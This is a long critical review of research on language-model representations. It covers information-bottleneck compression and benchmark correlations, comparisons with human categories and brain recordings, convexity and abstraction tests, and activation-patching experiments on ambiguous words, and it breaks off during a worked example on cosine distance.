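The mathematics comes from the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published in 2000. It describes a representation by two amounts of mutual information. Complexity is how much the hidden states retain about the input. Expressivity is how much they tell about the output that the model has to predict. Conklin and colleagues call the ratio of the two optimality:

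Optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

X is the input, Y the output and Z the hidden states.

Suppose a tiny language has four equally common words, "the", "my", "will" and "must". A noun always follows the first two and a verb always follows the last two. Identifying the current word takes 2 bits, but predicting whether a noun or a verb comes next takes only 1 bit. A model could arrange its hidden states in several ways:

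| Hidden states | Complexity | Expressivity | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each word | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| "the" with "my", "will" with "must" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| "the" with "will", "my" with "must" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |

The second arrangement keeps only the information that helps with the prediction. It also recovers the grammatical distinction between determiners and auxiliary verbs without being given it.

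The theory defines the best representation as the one that minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

where β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth. At β = 2 the three arrangements score 0, −1 and 1, so the second is best. At β = 0.5 prediction is worth so little that a single state for all four words, which scores 0, beats all three. Varying β traces a curve of optimal representations, called the bound, and no representation can lie beyond it.

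Conklin and colleagues used the soft-entropy estimator to measure real models on 10,000 passages of web text, averaging over layers. In the simplest version, X is the current token and Y is the next one. Other versions use sequences of two, three or four tokens for both X and Y. Y can extend past the next token because training also adjusts the hidden states of earlier tokens to reduce errors in later predictions.

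### Training at three sizes

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that networks learn in two phases, first gaining information about the output, then losing information about the input that doesn't help predict it. Testing this in a language model requires copies of the model saved during training, which few developers release. Conklin and colleagues relied mainly on OLMo2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

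The 7-billion-parameter model followed the prediction closely. Complexity and expressivity rose at first. Around the time the model's loss began to level off, complexity started to fall while expressivity held steady. This second phase took up most of training. Conklin recalls in an interview reported by Bhatia (2026), in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, that the path looks like the numeral 7 when plotted with complexity on the horizontal axis. The 32-billion-parameter model also expanded and then compressed.

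The 1-billion model completed the first phase but not the second. It oscillated for much of the remaining training and drifted slowly away from the bound. Bhatia's article treats this as a theoretical explanation for why performance drops off below about 7 billion parameters, but two other families of models make a fixed threshold unlikely:

| Model | Training tokens | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
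| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | Drifts away from the bound |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | Fails to approach the bound |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | Compresses |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | Still expanding |

Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the amount and variety of its data, and that the larger Pythia model had not trained for long enough. This explanation fits all four rows, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the model families also differ in their data and training methods. A proper test would be to train models of the same size on different amounts of the same data.

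### What predicted the benchmark scores

For the comparison across models, Conklin and colleagues took 47 open models from six families. They correlated each measure with the models' average score on six benchmarks, which cover expert knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, mixed reasoning puzzles, long stories such as murder mysteries, and following exact instructions. The correlations compare rankings, so they don't assume a straight-line relationship:

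| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The text used to measure the first three came from the general web, not the benchmarks, so the measures didn't just reflect familiarity with the test questions.

Oddly, expressivity predicts almost nothing about performance, even though training rewards information about upcoming text. The better models had about as much of this information as the others but retained less about the current token. A model's optimality therefore seems to depend largely on how much information it discards.

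Preference information, the strongest predictor, has little to do with the structure of language. Conklin and colleagues took prompts with two answers each, one that raters preferred and one they rejected. They then measured how much knowing which kind of answer a model was processing reduced uncertainty about its hidden states. They point out that the preferred answers were often more relevant or more correct. A model that represents the difference between good and bad answers is likely to do well on tests that require good answers, so the high correlation is not very surprising.

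Models gain some of their preference information after pre-training, when developers train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In the Llama family, models with this further training consistently had more preference information than those without it. In the Gemma family, only the most recent generation showed a consistent difference. Complexity changed little in either family, which suggests that most compression happens during pre-training and that later training changes which information is present.

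### From word identity to local context

Conklin and colleagues divided each model's remaining information into the part that the current token explains, the parts that each of the three preceding tokens adds, and a residual. The result most relevant to the linguistic standards is that models in which the current token explained a smaller share scored higher on the benchmarks, as did models in which the preceding tokens added larger shares. These are partly the same finding, because the shares must add up to one.

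This counts against "one word, one representation" as an ideal. If a model gave "bank" the same hidden state everywhere, all its information about the word would fall in the token's share. In the better models, the state for "bank" depended more on whether "savings" or "river" came before it. This variation was orderly, because disorderly variation would have been counted in the residual. Among Conklin and Smith's small parsing models, the larger and more accurate ones had likewise separated word pairs better and single words worse.

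In the thesis, Conklin had already found the same shift in older language models. Five versions of BERT and five of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model first learned to separate words, then for most of training each word's states came to depend more on its neighbours. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones used more of their space for context and less for the word itself.

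Larger Pythia models have both more layers and longer vectors, so Conklin used a set of BERT models to vary one at a time. Increasing either raised the share of contextual information, but longer vectors had a much stronger effect. Longer vectors also separated word pairs and triples better, which extra layers did not clearly do. Extra layers mainly increased the residual, which may contain grammatical or semantic information that short word sequences can't capture.

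The thesis also includes a comparison that largely removes the influence of model size. Conklin measured 25 BERT models that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting point. Each model had then been fine-tuned five times on each of several tasks. The two tasks Conklin discusses in detail are judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

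| Measure before fine-tuning | Opinion task | Inference task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of information about the word | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Share of information about context | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Disentanglement of words | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Disentanglement of contexts | −0.20 | 0.16 |

Conklin's explanation is that words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" often reveal an opinion on their own, whereas inference depends on how words combine. If this is correct, more context isn't always better, and the best balance depends on the task. The table gives less support for disentanglement. Separating word pairs correlated with higher accuracy in Conklin and Smith's ten CFQ runs, but the corresponding correlation in the table was weak for one task and slightly negative for the other.

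The published p-values appear to treat all 125 fine-tuned models as independent, although there were only 25 different sets of pre-trained states. With 25 independent data points, the correlation of 0.41 for inference would still just reach significance (p ≈ 0.04), but the correlation of 0.25 for opinions would not (p ≈ 0.23). This is a rough check, because averaging the five results for each pre-trained model would remove some noise and might strengthen both correlations.

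### Whether this is still a standard from linguistics

Conklin and Smith began with standards that a linguist would recognise, but the information bottleneck itself requires none of them. It would apply equally well to a network that predicts the weather, with measurements in place of words.

The optimal arrangement can even conflict with the original standards. In the tiny language above, it gives "the" and "my" the same hidden state, so its disentanglement for words is poor. This is optimal because the choice between the two words doesn't affect what follows. In real text it often does, so a good model would keep some of the difference because it helps prediction. Distinctions that matter only to linguists wouldn't help prediction, so a good model wouldn't need to keep them.

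Conklin and colleagues take the term "expressivity" from linguistic research by Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, in which invented languages became compositional under pressure to be both simple and informative. Complexity and expressivity are closely related to those two pressures. The work therefore borrows an explanation of why languages have structure, rather than a list of the structures a good representation must have. This is a looser kind of borrowing, but probably a more useful one for a model whose internal categories nobody knows in advance.

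The change also makes the claim harder to test as a claim about language. If optimality predicts performance, that supports the general view that learning is compression, which Conklin and colleagues trace through statistics, machine learning and cognitive science. Only the finding about context concerns anything specifically linguistic, and it is based on neighbouring tokens rather than parts of speech, phrases or senses.

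### Related models and model size

With 47 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.52 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.70. But these models come from six families, and models in a family often share data, vocabulary and training methods. If the 47 provide only as much evidence as 15 unrelated models, the interval widens to about 0.01 to 0.82. Nobody knows how many unrelated models the 47 are equivalent to, but the published p-value of less than 0.001 overstates the evidence.

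A single model family can also produce a correlation. If one developer's models score well because of better data and also happen to have low complexity, they can make low complexity correlate with high performance even if complexity has no effect on performance. The evidence would be more convincing if optimality ranked models correctly by performance within each family.

Size is another possible cause of both compression and high scores, since larger models usually do better on benchmarks and the smallest OLMo2 model failed to compress. Conklin and colleagues therefore also calculated partial correlations, which control for the number of parameters. The correlations above don't include this adjustment.

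Adjusting for parameters would not account for the amount and quality of the training data. Two models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly in both, and the newer one has often had more training on better text. Depth may also matter, because the measures average over layers. Hidden states near the input are still close to the token's starting vector, and a few such layers affect the average more in a 12-layer model than in a 64-layer one. A deeper model could therefore appear to have less information about the token even if both models processed it in the same way. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since the BERT models with longer vectors shifted towards context at the same depth.

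Model families also split text into tokens differently, so one model may treat "unhappiness" as a single token and another as three. Information about the word counts towards the current token in the first model, but partly towards preceding tokens in the second. These differences could account for some of the apparent shift from words to context.

Conklin and colleagues suggest that a developer could measure optimality during training and keep the saved copy of the model with the highest value. This would avoid most of the problems above, because all the copies would have the same size, vocabulary and data source. It would also take much less computation than running many benchmarks. Conklin and colleagues leave the experiment to future work.

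### Short contexts and an approximate bound

A language model's input is all the preceding text, up to 512 tokens in this study, but the measures take account of four tokens at most. This limit affects what optimality means. With the full input, expressivity can't exceed complexity, because a hidden state can only predict the future from what it retains about the past. But this doesn't hold if complexity includes only the current token. In "once upon a time", the state for "a" also draws on "once upon", so it can contain more information about "time" than "a" alone would provide. For single tokens, optimality is better described as a comparison between how much information the states contain about the next token and how much they contain about the current one. A high value may mean that a model has replaced information about the current token with information about the next, which is useful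 but isn't quite the same as optimal compression.

Longer sequences have a different problem, which is that they repeat less often. If every three-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, the sequence before a prediction point would identify one hidden state exactly, and so would the sequence after it. Complexity and expressivity would then be equal, and every model would have an optimality of 1, even one with random weights. Real samples contain plenty of repeated sequences, but the rare ones still push optimality towards 1. This may partly explain why models looked closer to optimal when Conklin and colleagues used longer sequences. Some of their four-token estimates crossed the bound, which they attribute to sparse data.

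The bound is also a simplification. Conklin and colleagues draw it as a straight line on which expressivity rises by one bit for each bit of complexity. Calculating the true curve requires finding the best possible encoder for the language, and their method stopped converging for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens. They defend the line by noting that the models are far from the point where the bound must flatten. On a scale from 0 to 1, that point was at 0.7 for the largest vocabulary they could handle, while no open model's complexity for single tokens was above 0.15 at the end of training.

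This shows that the line is long enough, but not that its slope is correct. In ordinary text, a word only makes certain continuations more likely, so even an ideal encoder may need more than one bit about the input for each bit about the output. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. The ratio can still be used to compare models on the same text, but a model close to the line doesn't necessarily compress optimally in the theory's strict sense.

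Optimality also fails to predict performance on one of the six benchmarks, which tests whether a model can follow exact instructions, such as including a keyword or keeping to a word count. The correlation was only 0.07, compared with 0.39 for preference information. This is a problem for any claim that optimality measures the quality of a representation in general. Conklin and colleagues reasonably explain the low correlation by arguing that predicting web text depends more on knowledge and reasoning than on following a prompt, so a model that is well compressed for web text may still lack what it needs to follow instructions.

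### Does compression cause generalisation?

Compression could improve performance by discarding detail that stops a model from generalising. In the interview with Bhatia, Conklin imagines someone learning to make an omelette by watching a cook whisk eggs with a fork in a red bowl. A learner who remembers every detail won't recognise an omelette that starts in a blue bowl, but one who remembers only "eggs in a pan" has forgotten too much. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* makes the same point about geometry. Discarding irrelevant detail puts things that play the same role close together, so what a model has learned about one applies to the others.

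Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the two predicted phases in small networks in 2017, but other researchers soon questioned their importance. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the compression can depend on the function a network applies to each neuron's activity. Some functions squeeze every value into a range such as −1 to 1. As the weights grow during training, more values move close to the ends of that range and fall into the same bins, so the measured information drops. This need not happen with a function that has no upper limit. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued that a network can generalise without compressing.

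Saxe's explanation doesn't transfer directly to language models, whose hidden states have no such limits. But a similar artefact is possible, because soft entropy also falls if all the states drift towards a common direction. Such a drift would tend to reduce both complexity and expressivity. It therefore explains the single-token results poorly, since only complexity fell, but it could explain the results for sequences of three or four tokens, where both fell. Conklin and colleagues instead attribute the fall in both to the similarity between the text before and after any point in a longer stretch, which makes it hard for a model to compress one without the other.

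Some evidence in the thesis supports Goldfeld. The five BERT models whose training Conklin followed became more contextual without compressing overall, although the Pythia models did compress. Conklin suggests that BERT may not have trained for long enough. Among the 25 BERT models, overall entropy had almost no relationship with accuracy on the inference task (0.04) and only a weak one on the opinion task (−0.15). This doesn't contradict the later study, because overall entropy isn't the same as complexity. It does show that some differences in performance are more closely related to what the states are about than to how compressed they are.

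Researchers can test the causal claim by changing how much a model compresses. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes a training method that alternates between fitting the data and compressing the representations. In a GPT-2 model trained on web text, the method halved a measure of the representations' entropy and reduced the prediction loss by 4.8 per cent. In a separate test on multiplication, it improved out-of-distribution generalisation by 35 per cent. This is better causal evidence than a correlation across finished models, but the method also changes the course of training. Comparing it with a schedule that alternates between two phases without compressing the representations would help show whether compression caused the improvements.

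## Comparisons with human categories and brain recordings

People also compress information when they group things into categories. The word "bird" covers thousands of species, and someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can guess that it has feathers and lays eggs. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models balance compression against preserving meaning in the same way people do.

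### Typical birds and typical furniture

Shani and colleagues took their human data from three classic psychology studies, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). Participants judged how well each item fitted a category. An orange is a typical fruit, for example, and a squash is not. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Shani and colleagues compared these data with more than 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters, and with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector.

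To test category membership, the researchers divided the items into groups with k-means, an algorithm that keeps the distances within each group small. They then scored the overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' starting vectors and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching models a hundred times its size.

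The size of the overlap is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives much lower scores for the starting vectors, at 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and no more than 0.17 for any left-to-right model. The same table contains negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so the mistake may be in the table.

For typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector is to the vector for its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with the human ratings. These are the results for starting vectors:

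| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Later layers did not help. At the layer where BERT-large grouped the items best, its correlations were −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues conclude that models learn the boundaries of categories but miss most of their internal structure.

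That may be too strong. "Birds such as" is presumably followed by "robins" more often than by "penguins", so a model that predicts text well has to represent typicality somehow. It could do so along a few directions that hardly affect the overall similarity between "robin" and "bird". Starting vectors are also poorly suited to testing for typicality, because Llama models split the average item into 2.2 tokens and a fragment of a word has little meaning of its own. Splitting can't fully explain the low correlations, though, because Gemma models split items less often and most of their correlations are also low.

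### Whether human categories are inefficient

To compare the two kinds of category, Shani and colleagues adapted the information bottleneck:

L = I(X; C) + β × spread

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. Eight items split into two equal groups give 1 bit, and eight groups of one give 3 bits. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. A low L means compact categories that take few bits. With β set to 1, the models' clusters always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that allow more flexible reasoning.

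However, the test almost guarantees this result, because it measures spread in the model's own vector space and k-means picks the groups that make this spread small. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, roughly by whether they fly or swim, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the seal at 5.

| Grouping | Bits | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin and bat, penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
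| robin and penguin, bat and seal | 1 | 4 | 5 |

K-means produces the first grouping, while people choose the second, which separates birds from mammals and predicts much better which of the animals lay eggs. K-means would probably score better than the human categories even if the vectors were random numbers. The comparison shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's space, but it doesn't show how compactly people represent anything, because the formula doesn't measure human representations.

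Even if models did compress more than people, their representations would be worse only if they had lost distinctions that their task requires. People use categories to decide what to eat and what to avoid, whereas a language model uses them to predict text. Shani and colleagues compared L with scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, for 13 models and found no significant correlation (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive. The finding also doesn't contradict Conklin and colleagues' result for optimality, which concerns upcoming text rather than groups of nouns.

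### Everything between two members

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a standard that depends on the shape of a concept. In his theory, natural concepts are convex regions of a mental space, which means that anything between two members is also a member. Any shade between two reds is red, for instance. Formally, a region S is convex if, for all x and y in S and every t from 0 to 1,

t x + (1 − t) y is also in S

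According to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), Gärdenfors based the convexity standard on experimental evidence, including how people divide up colours, and on how easily people learn convex regions. Someone who has seen two examples of a convex concept can infer that everything between them also belongs to it. The standard applies to concepts, not word forms, since a point halfway between a riverbank and a savings bank need not mean anything.

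In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) devised two tests of convexity for neural networks. In the straight-line test, they take two hidden states that the model assigns to the same class and place ten evenly spaced points on the line between them. They run the remaining layers on each point and count how many the model assigns to that class. Rotating or stretching the space does not change the result, an advantage over Conklin and Smith's bins. In the graph test, they connect every hidden state to its ten nearest neighbours, find the shortest path between two members of a class, and calculate the share of states along the path that belong to that class. A crescent-shaped class can pass the graph test but fail the straight-line test, because the straight line between its tips runs outside the class.

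They applied the tests to models of images, speech, body movement, blood cells and text. The text model was RoBERTa, and its classes were 20 newsgroup topics. In every domain, the classes were far more convex than randomly labelled ones, and fine-tuning generally made them more convex.

Part of this is true by construction. The last step of such a model scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and picks the class with the highest score. If class A scores higher than class B at both x and y, it also does so at every weighted average of x and y. Every class in the last layer is therefore convex in the straight-line sense, whatever the model has learned, so only the earlier layers can provide evidence about learning.

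Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning were also easier for the model to recognise afterwards, with correlations of 0.22 for the graph test and 0.24 for the straight-line test. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Communications*, Jensen (2025) writes that "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn". But these correlations explain only 5 to 6 per cent of the variation between classes. If Tětková and colleagues included every class, 1,000 of the 1,042 were image classes, so the figures would be almost no evidence about text. Some classes may also be easier than others, which would make them both more convex before fine-tuning and easier to recognise afterwards.

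Convexity may also be related to how similar a model is to people. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that the two are correlated in image models.

### A classifier that must work in new conditions

A classifier can often read a property from a set of hidden states even when the states are not usefully organized. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stricter test for brain recordings.

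Two monkeys learned whether to release or keep holding a button when they saw each of four images. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning, and later they changed back. After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong, but they then did better than chance on the other images the first time each appeared under the new rules. They had evidently inferred that the whole set of rules, or context, had changed.

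Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Researchers ordinarily train a linear classifier to identify the context on some trials of every kind, then test it on other trials of the same kinds. To measure cross-condition generalisation, they test it on kinds of trial left out of training, such as unrewarded trials after training only on rewarded ones. The score is the average over all such ways of dividing the conditions. If it is above chance, Bernardi and colleagues say the brain area represents the context in an abstract format.

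Just after an image appeared, an ordinary classifier could identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, but a classifier trained on some conditions and tested on others performed at chance. The region encoded the context, but in a different form for each condition.

None of the three areas separated the factors completely. The task's eight conditions can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways, and classifiers could learn nearly all of these divisions. That would be impossible if the brain represented only context, action and reward on separate axes. The monkeys' brains would therefore also fail a standard that required complete separation of the factors.

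The abstract format also seemed to matter for behaviour. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.065 to 0.069 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary accuracy did not fall significantly, but its estimated drops, 0.053 to 0.069, were nearly as large in the prefrontal areas and much less precise, so the data don't show that mistakes affected only the abstract format.

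### Inference in language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) turned this task into text. On each trial, the model saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and had to choose "left" or "right". The correct answers for all four words reversed without warning every 15 to 32 trials. Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if, after the first trial following each reversal, the model did significantly better than chance on the next word it had not yet seen with its new answer.

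The models met this criterion in 16.2 per cent of their sessions, far below the rate among 41 people who did the same task. The comparison favours the people, because Zeng and Wang excluded anyone whose overall accuracy was below 80 per cent, while the models only had to be reliably better than chance just before the switches.

They then compared hidden states from sessions with and without inference. They trained the cross-condition classifier to identify the context using two of the words and tested it on the other two. The parallelism score measures whether a change of context moves the hidden states for different words in the same direction, and a score of 1 means the directions are identical.

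| | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Context: ordinary accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Context: cross-condition accuracy | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Context: parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Word: ordinary accuracy | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word: cross-condition accuracy | 0.992 | 0.994 |

The models always distinguished the words, but their representation of the context changed with inference. The difference was clearest in the top third of the layers, where cross-condition accuracy was 0.814 without inference and 0.916 with it.

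This fits the idea that abstract geometry supports inference, but there are simpler explanations. Larger models showed inference much more often (r = 0.83 with the logarithm of size), so the sessions with inference come disproportionately from large models, which may differ in many other ways. Comparing sessions of the same model would remove this problem. Ordinary accuracy also rose by 0.074, compared with 0.096 for cross-condition accuracy, so most of the improvement may come from having more information about the context, and only a small part from a better format for it.

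Abstract geometry was not enough for inference either. Just before each new word appeared, cross-condition accuracy for context was already about 0.90 in sessions without inference, compared with 0.93 in sessions with it. Many models apparently represented the context in an abstract format but failed to apply it to the next word.

Zeng and Wang also trained models to have the geometry. They rewarded parallel directions for context, response and outcome, without training the models to predict text, and the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent. Applying this training to the lower layers alone had little effect. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of sessions, but the method used the correct context and response for every trial, so it may have taught the models about the task as well as changing the geometry. Repeating the training with shuffled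 labels would help separate the two effects. Ordinary training on similar sequences raised the share more, to 76.1 per cent, and increased parallelism without directly rewarding it.

### When abstract geometry arises

Abstract geometry can develop in the brain through learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons' preferences for one context or another did not initially carry over between two sets of coloured stimuli (r = −0.15, not significant), but did after training (r = 0.37).

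Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out mathematically when the same thing should happen in a simple network. Their objects have a shape and a colour. The abstraction score α is the cosine similarity between the direction from circle to square among red objects and the same direction among blue ones, so it is a form of parallelism. In a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, training leads to

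α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x describes the inputs and ν_y describes the outputs the network has to learn. Each is the strength of whatever is specific to a combination, such as red squares, divided by the strength of shape itself. If the required output depends on shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, whatever the value of ν_x. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, α is only 0.33.

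Researchers who design a classification task can choose clean outputs, but the next word in a text often depends on particular combinations. The theory therefore gives reason to expect partial abstraction in language models, much like the word-specific remainder that Houghton and colleagues found for nouns and verbs. It also predicts that abstraction increases with depth when the outputs are more orderly than the inputs. Finally, it predicts that abstraction can peak during training and then decline, so a measurement may depend on when training stopped.

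Yang and colleagues also proved that two common nonlinear functions can only preserve or weaken positive abstraction at the point where a network applies them. They tested this in the language model Gemma 4 by removing the nonlinear function from the block just before the hidden states they measured. Abstraction increased for all 18 relations they tested between words in two languages, such as "man" and the Spanish *hombre*, but classifiers became only about one percentage point more accurate on new cases.

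Numbers are an example of properties that are not all independent. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, gave four language models sentences about the numbers 1 to 9 in tasks such as counting, comparing and adding. Each task mostly used its own part of the vector space, but the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement across tasks. After the researchers rotated and rescaled the arrangements to match as closely as possible, the average mismatch between tasks was 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 with the numbers shuffled. Numbers of similar size were close together, as in human judgements, where people take longer to compare 1 with 2 than 1 with 9.

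In a Qwen model trained further on mathematics, the direction for odd or even was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for size, while the direction for prime or composite was at 68.8 degrees to it. These angles fit the numbers from 1 to 9, where the odd and even numbers both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75. Representing primality at right angles to size would therefore leave out a real relationship. The 88.8 degrees is weaker evidence of a learned separation than it looks, because even random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the model uses any of these directions.

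### What resemblance to people is worth

Word2Vec's vectors match human typicality ratings two to four times as well as Llama 3.1 70B's, but Word2Vec can't tell one sense of "bank" from another or write a sentence. Likeness to people therefore doesn't measure the quality of a representation. Resemblance can also come from training on human text, and, as the objection about anthropocentrism implies, a difference from people need not be a defect.

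Resemblance to human categories matters more directly when people decide what counts as success. For example, a shop's search engine should treat squash as a vegetable if its customers do, even though botanists classify it as a fruit.

Claims that a model resembles the brain also depend on which brain area researchers choose. Zeng and Wang call their models' geometry "hippocampal-like" because it resembles a pattern that other researchers had recorded in the human hippocampus. Zeng and Wang did not record brain activity from their own participants, who only did the task. In mice, Samborska and colleagues found that neurons in the prefrontal cortex generalised across problems with the same structure, while those in the hippocampus were more specific to each problem. Researchers can choose from several brain areas, species and moments in a task, so they will often find some match. A prediction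 made in advance would be much more convincing.

Brain research is probably most useful as a source of tests that don't depend on models resembling brains. Cross-condition generalisation, for example, came from work on monkeys, but a language model passes if a classifier trained on its internal states in some conditions also works in new ones, so the result can be interpreted without any brain recordings.

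## Interventions that test whether the measured structure matters

Harding and Yetman count a hidden state as a representation only if the model uses it. Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether a model uses sense-selective neurons by ablating them. Researchers can also copy, shift or replace whole hidden states and check whether the output changes. Such experiments suggest that the distance between two states poorly predicts how much their difference affects the output.

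### Swapping one "bank" for another

For activation patching, Scott and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The steep bank" and save the hidden state of "bank" after a chosen layer, say the tenth.
2. Run the model on "The local bank" up to the same layer.
3. Replace the state of "bank" with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual.
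4. Compare the words the model now predicts with those it predicted for each sentence before the swap.

If the model predicted "manager" after "The local bank" before the swap and predicts words that suit a riverbank afterward, the copied state caused the change, even though the later layers still had access to "local" and could have undone the swap.

The clue comes before "bank" because these models process text from left to right. Swapping the internal states at "bank" between "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" would do nothing, because the two sentences are identical up to and including that word.

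Scott and colleagues collected 190 candidate pairs for homonyms and 97 for polysemes whose meaning has drifted, such as "mouse". A language model drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. They kept a pair only if the model's predictions differed enough between the two contexts, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w)/Q(w)]

P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities of the next word w in the two contexts. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in one context, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, the divergence is 0.83.

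The threshold was 0.5 for the sentences used to measure distances, which left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs per model. For patching, the threshold was 1.0. The two contexts also had to share fewer than 40 per cent of their ten most likely next words and have the ambiguous word in the same position. That left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 polyseme pairs.

These are the results for homonyms. Distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two states. Each percentage is the share of the ten most likely words after a swap that matched those of the sentence that supplied the state.

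| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | Distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| | Words matched | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Words matched | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | Distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | Words matched | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

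In all three models, the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together. Polysemes followed the same pattern. The predictions for the two contexts, however, kept diverging and differed most in the late layers.

The states draw together only modestly. Converted to angles, the typical gap between them fell from about 63 to 59 degrees in Llama and from 68 to 55 in Qwen, where it rose again in the last layer. Scott and colleagues write that predictions differed most where the states were closest, but the late states were not closer than the early ones in any model. They also chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the curves.

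One control, meant to check that the distances reflected meaning, compared the states of "cat" in Llama across sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The two states were much closer together (0.22 in the middle layers) than the two states of a homonym (0.55). This rules out word order as the main cause of the homonym's larger distance, but not topic, because the reordered sentences are about the same things and the homonym sentences are not. A better control would put a word with only one meaning into two unrelated contexts.

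The late-layer patching result is partly automatic. After the last layer, a state can affect only the prediction at its own position, so the high figures make sense only if Scott and colleagues read the prediction at the swapped word itself. In that case, copying the final state necessarily copies the prediction. The middle-layer figures are more informative because much of the network has still to run and the original clue is still in the sentence. Copying a single state there carried over about two-thirds to four-fifths of the most likely words.

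Scott and colleagues also set all activity to zero at one layer at a time. In GPT-2 and Qwen, doing this in an early layer removed nearly all of the distance between the senses in later layers. Llama lost at most about 14 per cent of the distance but 95 to 100 per cent of the difference in predictions. Its states would therefore still have passed a test for separate senses, although its predictions hardly distinguished the two contexts. They found no clear explanation for the contrast between the models. Zeroing a layer puts a network in a condition that never occurred in training, so the resulting damage is weak evidence about how the network normally works.

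### How a small angle can make a large difference

The output step uses only certain directions in the hidden state, while the angle between two states depends on all of them. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is the same for both senses of "bank" and doesn't affect the choice between "loans" and "fishing". The model scores "loans" at 3 times the second number and "fishing" at −3 times that number.

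| | River "bank" | Money "bank" | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Late layer | (10, −1) | (10, 1) | 0.02 |

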